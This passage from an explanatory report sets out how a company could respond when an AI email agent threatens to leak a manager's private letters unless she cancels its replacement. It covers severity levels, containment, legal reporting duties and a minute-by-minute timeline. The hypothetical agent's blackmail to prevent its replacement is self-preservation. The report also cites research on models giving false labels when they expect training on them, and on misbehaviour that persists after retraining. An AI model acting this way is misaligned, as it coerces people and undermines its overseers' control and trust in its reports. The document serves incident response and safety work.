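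Reporting a threat doesn't remove the danger by itself. The agent threatened to tell all staff, and it can still do that after the manager has told one trusted person. But she no longer has to obey it to keep the company from finding out, and someone who can cut off the agent's access now knows that doing so is urgent. A human who makes threats also has more to lose if the target might report them.

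### Learning from reports without training on them

A developer could train the model on each reported conversation, with the threat replaced by a better answer. The number of reports would then probably fall, but it might be impossible to tell whether the model had become safer or had only stopped producing the kind of message that people report.

Suppose, using the invented figures, that training cuts a dangerous model's weekly chance of producing a reported threat from 40% to 2% but leaves it just as disposed to coerce people in other ways. Reports then no longer help the company identify a dangerous model, because harmless models produce them equally often. The estimated chance that the model is dangerous stays at 5% whether or not a threat is reported that week.

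This is roughly what happened when Kutasov and colleagues trained models on imitations of the blackmail test. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a related failure in OpenAI's GPT-4o. Researchers first trained the model on insecure code, which can make a model misbehave in conversations unrelated to code, and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Its rate of bad answers to standard questions fell to nearly zero, but it still misbehaved on two of the eight questions when the researchers added an instruction resembling the original coding task.

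The researchers had created that problem on purpose in an older model, and the remaining bad answers were infrequent. But the email agent could follow the same pattern. After training on reported blackmail, it might behave well in ordinary work and misbehave only when it again knew someone's secret and faced replacement.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) is more encouraging about retraining. Every kind of misbehaviour the researchers measured became less common as they retrained a model on good data, although some kinds hadn't quite returned to their original level after 180 steps. Retraining seemed to reverse the damage best when the new data resembled the data that had caused it. A developer that receives a report of blackmail is in a worse position, because it usually doesn't know which training data led to the behaviour.

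The developer can still learn from reports if it uses them to find a cause and test a remedy. Its investigators might read twenty reports and notice that every agent had access to private mail and had just learned that it would be replaced. They could then train the model on something other than the reports, such as the advice about ethical dilemmas that worked well for Kutasov and colleagues, and test it on scenarios based on the reports to see whether the threats had stopped. An improvement is more likely to be real if it appears in situations the model never saw in training.

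Keeping reports out of training takes some care because they can enter it by several routes. If the developer trains on ratings, a reviewer who gives a threatening message a low rating may be training the model without knowing it. The report button should therefore send reports somewhere separate from the ratings, and a company that rents a model should ask the developer to exclude reported conversations from its training data. Published transcripts may also end up in the training data for later models, so a public account could give numbers and a summary without the messages themselves.

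A developer can also make the reserved scenarios a less reliable test without training on any reports. If it makes a hundred versions of a model and releases the one that scores best on those scenarios, it may pick the version that happens to hide the problem best. Using the scenarios only for a final check on one or two candidates reduces this risk. If the developer does use some reports for training, it should split the reports between training and testing by type of situation. A random split would put nearly identical cases in both sets and make the test too easy.

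Models that help sort reports may need the same separation. Like Claude Mythos Preview in Lynch and colleagues' study, a sorting model might give false labels if it expects developers to train on them. The operator could tell the model that nobody will train on its labels, but should say so only if that is true.

The developer can keep the reports out of training and write its own training scenarios instead. The reports are hard to replace, because they are the only cases that show what the model does to real people who weren't testing it. Holding back the best examples of a dangerous behaviour may seem irresponsible while the model is still threatening people, but the operator can take the agent out of service in the meantime.

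## What should happen in the hours and days after a threat?

After someone reports a threat, the operator has to find out within minutes what the agent can still do, and decide within days whether to use it again. No AI developer or public body appears to have published a procedure for handling threats a model makes against its supervisors. The closest documents cover AI incidents in general. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on critical safety incidents, from detection to outside reporting, and the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026) covers roles and playbooks for security incidents. In September 2026, OpenAI also began introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

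RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found that companies' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation (passing an event to people with more authority or expertise under a fixed procedure). An operator therefore has to assemble its own steps from cybersecurity, crisis negotiation and the rules banks use when criminals coerce their staff. Nobody has tested the combination below on a real threat from an AI system.

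### The Bank of Ireland robbery

In a "tiger kidnapping", a gang holds someone's relatives captive until that person robs their own employer. Shane Travers worked in the Bank of Ireland's vaults at College Green in Dublin. In February 2009 a gang seized his girlfriend, her mother and her nephew. Travers arrived at work at about seven in the morning, which was normal for his job. According to IrishCentral's *Bank heist crooks nabbed*, staff filled four laundry sacks with €7.6 million for him, and more than ten minutes went by before anyone raised the alarm. He drove away with the money, and the gang released the hostages after he handed it over.

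The Independent reported that the authorities were angry because the bank's staff had not followed procedures introduced after earlier kidnappings. The justice minister confirmed that nobody had contacted the police until the money had left the building. RTÉ reported that the bank's chief executive emailed all staff to remind them of the procedures. The police recovered €1.7 million within hours, but €5.9 million was still missing when they made their first arrests.

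That November, criminals in Kilkenny held another bank official and his family. This time a response team assembled and took charge, under an existing agreement between the police and the banks. Garda Síochána's *Incident involving the false imprisonment in Kilkenny* (2009), a police appeal for witnesses, records that nobody was physically injured and no money was handed over.

Two cases can't show that the procedure caused the different outcomes, since the Kilkenny gang may have been less determined. The Dublin hostages also survived, so the late alarm there probably cost only money. But the Dublin case shows that a written procedure can fail because someone has to start it, and the gang had given Travers a very good reason not to.

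The manager of the email agent has less at stake than Travers had, and once her company knows about the threat, it can usually stop the agent. But reporting a threat can be risky, since kidnappers may be watching for the police and the agent can read the manager's mailbox. She should therefore report the threat by phone or in person.

### Who talks and who decides

Police forces commonly have one officer talk to a hostage-taker and another decide what to do. The negotiator can truthfully say that he has no power to grant demands, and each demand takes time because he has to pass it on. The arrangement works a little like the bank time locks that Schelling described. It also protects the decision from the negotiator's feelings, which may shift after hours of talking with a frightened or sympathetic person.

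In the email case, the manager who receives the threat can also cancel Friday's replacement. As soon as she reports the message, the company should give that decision to someone with no letters at stake, such as the head of operations. It could also require two people to approve any change to a planned replacement, even when there has been no threat. The agent's instructions could then truthfully state that no single person can cancel a replacement.

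Operators have less reason to keep talking than police negotiators, who need time because they can't safely reach the hostages. An operator that can cut off an agent in five minutes gains little from a conversation, which also gives a persuasive model more chances to influence whoever is reading. Nobody should reply unless the operator can't remove the agent's access before the deadline. In that case, someone other than the target can send a short holding message that promises nothing.

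### The first hour

The manager first leaves the exchange as it is. She doesn't reply, cancel the replacement or delete the message. She also stops approving the agent's other requests, because one that looks routine could be part of its plan to send the letters.

Then she saves what she can see, even if she can only photograph the screen, in case the agent deletes its messages as Bing did with Seth Lazar. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a proposed timeline for developers, reserves the first six hours for preserving evidence, before anyone settles on an explanation. Responders secure the logs, note which version of the model was running, copy the full sequence of prompts and outputs, and keep their observations separate from their interpretations.

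Saving a record of the exchange matters more with AI than with ordinary software. Microsoft points out that responders to a traditional security incident can replay what happened, but a model may answer the same prompt differently the next day. If nobody saved Wednesday's exchange, the company may not be able to reproduce it. The copies should be stored where the agent can't edit them, and only a few people should have access, because they may contain the letters.

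The manager should bring in a second person within minutes and give them a specific job, since having someone else there doesn't help much by itself. Several people at the Bank of Ireland filled the sacks even though they must have known something was wrong. The second person's job is to call the duty security officer at once, even if the manager has begun to have doubts, and not to help her decide whether the threat is serious.

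The officer then has to check what the agent could do and restrict it. Most companies' security plans follow a sequence from the American standards agency NIST, which RockCyber's *AI Incident Response Playbook* (2026) summarises as preparation, then detection and analysis, then containment and recovery, then a review. NIST replaced that version in 2025, but many plans still use its order. With a deadline of an hour, the officer should begin containment before finishing the analysis. She does this by removing whatever permission the threatened harm requires, which here is the right to send mail.

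It is safer to cut the agent's connections, then save its state, and only then switch it off. Closing its session straight away may erase its working memory and won't stop a message it has already scheduled. The officer also looks for forwarding rules, copied files, passwords the agent may have found in the mailbox, and tasks it has handed to other agents.

RockCyber argues that security plans assume a human intruder, and that when the actor is a model, containment means correcting its behaviour. That seems the wrong priority for an operator in the first hour, because correcting a model takes a developer weeks and may not work. The *Code of Practice for GPAI (2025)*, the EU's code for general-purpose AI, is more helpful because it defines insider threats to include AI models as well as disgruntled employees. This suggests that an operator could start by removing the model's access, as companies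 already know how to do for an employee in a few minutes.

### Severity levels

The officer needs to know in advance which actions she can take without asking anyone. RAND found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over an AI system should trigger an emergency response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a scale, but its top level describes a fundamental failure of control with harm to national security, so nearly every office threat would fall near the bottom. The levels below are one way to make finer distinctions.

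| Level | What the operator knows | Immediate response | Who may order it | Who may lift it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The words are fiction or a quotation, and nobody real faces harm | Log the output and confirm the source | Reviewer | Reviewer |
| 2 | The agent threatened a real person but could not have carried out the threat | Remove the access involved | Duty officer | Head of security |
| 3 | The agent could carry out the threat, or nobody knows yet | Pause the agent | Duty officer | Head of operations, with the head of security |
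| 4 | Harm has begun, someone's life is at risk, or the agent is getting round restrictions | Pause all agents using the same model, where that is safe, and call outside help | Duty officer, who then tells the chief executive | Chief executive, after an investigation |

The level depends on what the agent can do, not on the tone of its message. A polite note from an agent that holds the letters therefore ranks higher (level 3) than a lurid one from an agent that can't send anything (level 2). If the officer doesn't know whether the agent can act, she assumes it can, and lowers the level if she finds that it can't.

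One person can order a pause, but only someone more senior can lift it, because pausing needlessly can cost far less than failing to pause when needed. Suppose a four-hour pause costs the company $2,000 in delayed work, and a leak would do $200,000 of harm. A pause that would prevent the leak is worthwhile if the chance of a leak in those four hours is above 1%. An officer who had to find an executive first might lose the only hour in which pausing helps. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management (2026)*, which deals with much larger emergencies, recommends matching the response to the severity and keeping each measure in place until someone has verified that the danger is over.

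### What a pause costs

Pausing an AI system usually delays work that people depend on. Suppose the email agent handles 400 messages a day and staff can manage 150 without it. After a two-day pause, 500 customers are waiting for an answer, and some of them may have a flooded house or an unpaid hospital bill. If the agent or its replacement can handle 600 messages a day, it needs another two and a half days to clear the backlog while also answering new messages.

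In other settings, a pause could be more dangerous than the threat. A hospital that stops an agent in charge of medicine deliveries needs someone else to make them. Operators therefore can't apply the table mechanically to systems that keep people safe, and they should work out beforehand which functions they can stop and in what order.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising a proposal for developers, recommends deciding before an incident what would trigger a model's withdrawal and who can authorise it, and arranging fallbacks for customers. For the insurance company, these might be a list of urgent claims, a few staff trained to answer them and a simpler program that acknowledges the rest. A fallback that lets the company manage for a week without the agent also makes a threat to stop answering claims much weaker.

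A narrower restriction is sometimes enough. The agent could keep drafting replies from claim forms for staff to send, as long as it no longer has access to the mailbox. But it could still threaten reviewers through its drafts.

Outsiders can also exploit automatic pauses. If every threatening output shut down the agent for two days, anyone who wanted to disrupt the company could plant a threat in an invoice. Operators therefore have reason to lift a pause quickly once investigators have found the planted text and blocked its source. They should still pause the agent immediately, because the first hour of a pause causes little disruption.

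### Protecting the person the agent threatened

After the robbery, the police arrested Shane Travers and questioned him for 48 hours but never charged him, according to the Irish Examiner's *Bank official sues over tiger kidnap*. He later sued the bank, claiming that it had tried to make him a scapegoat. The police had to consider whether he was involved, since an employee can stage such a kidnapping. But his case is a warning to employers, because colleagues who followed it may have concluded that a victim who comes forward becomes a suspect.

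The insurance company will also need to rule out that the manager or a colleague wrote the message. It can check the logs for this without treating her as the likely culprit. Someone outside her department should tell her what the company has done, whether the letters are still at risk and who knows about them. If a leak remains possible, she may prefer to tell a few people about the letters before the agent does, but that should be her choice. The letters may also name other people who need protection, such as a relative or another patient.

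### Finding the source

Once the agent is contained, investigators can work out whether the threat came from requested fiction, planted text, a human instruction or the model itself. They begin with the input, because finding a sentence in an attachment is easier than explaining a model's behaviour. If the text was planted, they should check which other agents read the same document. If a colleague instructed the agent to make the threat, they should involve the company's lawyers and probably the police, and search for copies the colleague kept. If they find no fiction request, planted text or human instruction, they should send the record to the model's developer, who can look for the same pattern elsewhere.

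Operators may need AI to search a long log, and it can fail at this. Allens' *AI models broke out of a testing environment* (2026) describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, tried to analyse an attack with commercial models. Their safety filters blocked every query as a request for help with hacking. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. Operators can avoid this delay by choosing and testing such a model in advance. It should also be a different model from the one under investigation, because Claude Mythos Preview often mislabelled another AI's refusals when it expected the labels to affect training.

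Asking the agent why it made the threat is not very informative, because the explanation is more output from the same system and may reflect the wording of the question more than what happened. Investigators who still want to ask should first save the original record, then question an isolated copy of the agent.

### Who outside the company has to know?

New laws require AI developers to report serious incidents, but they usually wouldn't cover a threat that did no harm. *California SB 53 (2025)* applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, so an insurer that rents a model has no duty under it. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

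The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be extortion if a person did it. But the risk has to involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A report is due only after such harm has happened, and any harm from the clinic letters would be far below these thresholds.

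Another part of the definition applies even if no harm results. It covers a model that uses deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An open threat isn't obviously deceptive, but if a model bluffed one of its developer's reviewers into switching off a monitor, the developer would have to consider whether the bluff counted. The same bluff against a manager at the insurance company probably wouldn't count, because the deception has to target the developer.

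LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* criticises the high threshold and the lack of any duty on companies to report a specific danger before it causes harm. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition, so it has the same gap. Its deadline is shorter, at 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry. Illinois has also enacted incident reporting for the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

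European rules cover smaller harms. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and they can show compliance by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI*. According to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026. Under the code, a first report is due within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. Developers have 15 days for serious harm to health or property, or for a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. They then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

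The code counts mental as well as physical health. If the manager became seriously ill because of the message, her developer might have to report the threat even though the agent never sent a letter. If she was only shaken, the event looks more like what the code calls a near miss, where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Developers don't have to report near misses separately, but they include them as background when they report a related serious incident.

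Separate EU rules apply to high-risk AI systems, such as those that price life or health insurance. The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on reporting incidents involving these systems. An agent that only drafts mail would probably not be high-risk. The EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

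Part of the difficulty is that "AI incident" has no agreed definition. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI (2025)* found none as of July 2025, and itself counts both harmful events and near misses. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that sorts news stories about AI. The monitor's entry *AI Models Defy Shutdown* classes the 2025 blackmail tests as a "hazard" rather than an "incident" because no harm had occurred. An AI system wrote that classification, but the human-written laws lead to much the same result.

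This may change. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations to expand incident reporting, require companies to have verified ways of shutting down their models, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The recommendations are not law. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that California bills usually take effect the following January, so a bill passed in 2027 would normally apply from 2028.

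The insurance company should tell the developer anyway. Under the EU code, developers are expected to make it easier for customers to report serious incidents, so a channel may already exist, and the developer is the only party likely to hear from several customers with the same problem. Older laws may matter more to the company than AI laws. For example, if the letters had gone to all staff, European data protection law would generally have given the company 72 hours to notify the regulator. Fear of blame can delay a report. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but doubts whether this will hold in practice.

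### Returning the agent to service

A week without another threat is poor evidence that the agent is safe, since the situation that led to the threat may not have come up again. The company needs a testable explanation for the threat, a change that addresses the cause, and approval from someone who doesn't depend on the agent to meet next month's targets.

Investigators can recreate the situation for an isolated copy of the agent, with an invented secret in place of the clinic letters and no real mail access. They have to run it many times because the model's output varies. If the copy makes no threats in 100 runs, its true threat rate in that situation could still be as high as about 3%, at a 95% confidence level. About 300 runs without a threat would lower that limit to 1%. These figures assume that the copy behaves as it would in real work, which is doubtful for models that recognise tests.

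Restricting an agent's permissions is more dependable than relying on a good test result. An agent that drafts claims letters doesn't need access to a manager's whole mailbox, and without that access it would never have found the clinic letters. Even if the company can't find the cause of the threat, it could return the agent to work but limit it to claim forms, have a reviewer approve every message, and withhold information about when it will be replaced.

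### The email agent with a deadline of 55 minutes

Suppose the agent sends its message at 14:05 on Wednesday, threatening to forward the manager's letters to all staff unless she cancels Friday's replacement by 15:00. The company has prepared the procedure, and the manager sees the message at 14:12.

| Time | Who | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 14:12 | Manager | Photographs the message, doesn't reply and stops approving the agent's work |
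| 14:14 | Manager | Walks to a colleague, who phones the duty security officer |
| 14:17 | Duty officer | Declares level 3 and tells the mail administrator to block everything the agent sends |
| 14:21 | Mail administrator | Blocks outgoing mail, then removes access to the mailbox and files, leaving the session open |
| 14:25 | Head of operations | Takes over the decision about the replacement and confirms that it will go ahead |
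| 14:30 | Duty officer | Copies the logs, instructions and model version to storage the agent can't reach |
| 14:40 | Mail administrator | Finds a message to all staff scheduled for 15:00, saves a copy and cancels it |
| 14:45 | Claims supervisor | Moves urgent claims to trained staff |
| 15:00 | Duty officer | Watches the mail server as the deadline passes, then saves the agent's state and stops it |
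| 15:30 | Personnel officer | Meets the manager and explains what is known about the letters |
| 17:00 | Investigator | Finds no request for fiction, planted text or human instruction, and contacts the developer |
| Thursday | Company lawyer | Checks data protection and other reporting duties |
| Friday | Head of operations | Approves the replacement, without access to managers' mailboxes |

The administrator had to look beyond the agent's own account because of the scheduled message. Depending on the mail system, blocking the agent might not have stopped a message already waiting on the server.

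If the manager had first seen the threat at 14:55, the officer would have the administrator hold all mail addressed to the whole staff, whoever sent it, and leave everything else until after the 15:00 deadline. This might also delay harmless notices.

Suppose instead that the administrator finds at 14:40 that the agent has already copied the letters to an outside website. Blocking its mail no longer fully protects the manager, but cancelling the replacement wouldn't either, since the copy would still exist. The head of operations goes ahead with the replacement, the company asks the website to remove the file, and the personnel officer tells the manager straight away instead of at 15:30.

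She might also have cancelled the replacement at 14:13, before telling anyone. The head of operations would then restore it at 14:25, after the administrator had blocked the agent's mail, because restoring it earlier could prompt the agent to send the letters.

The replacement agent may make the same kind of threat if it runs on the same model. The company can still install it on Friday as scheduled, but should first test it in the recreated situation too.
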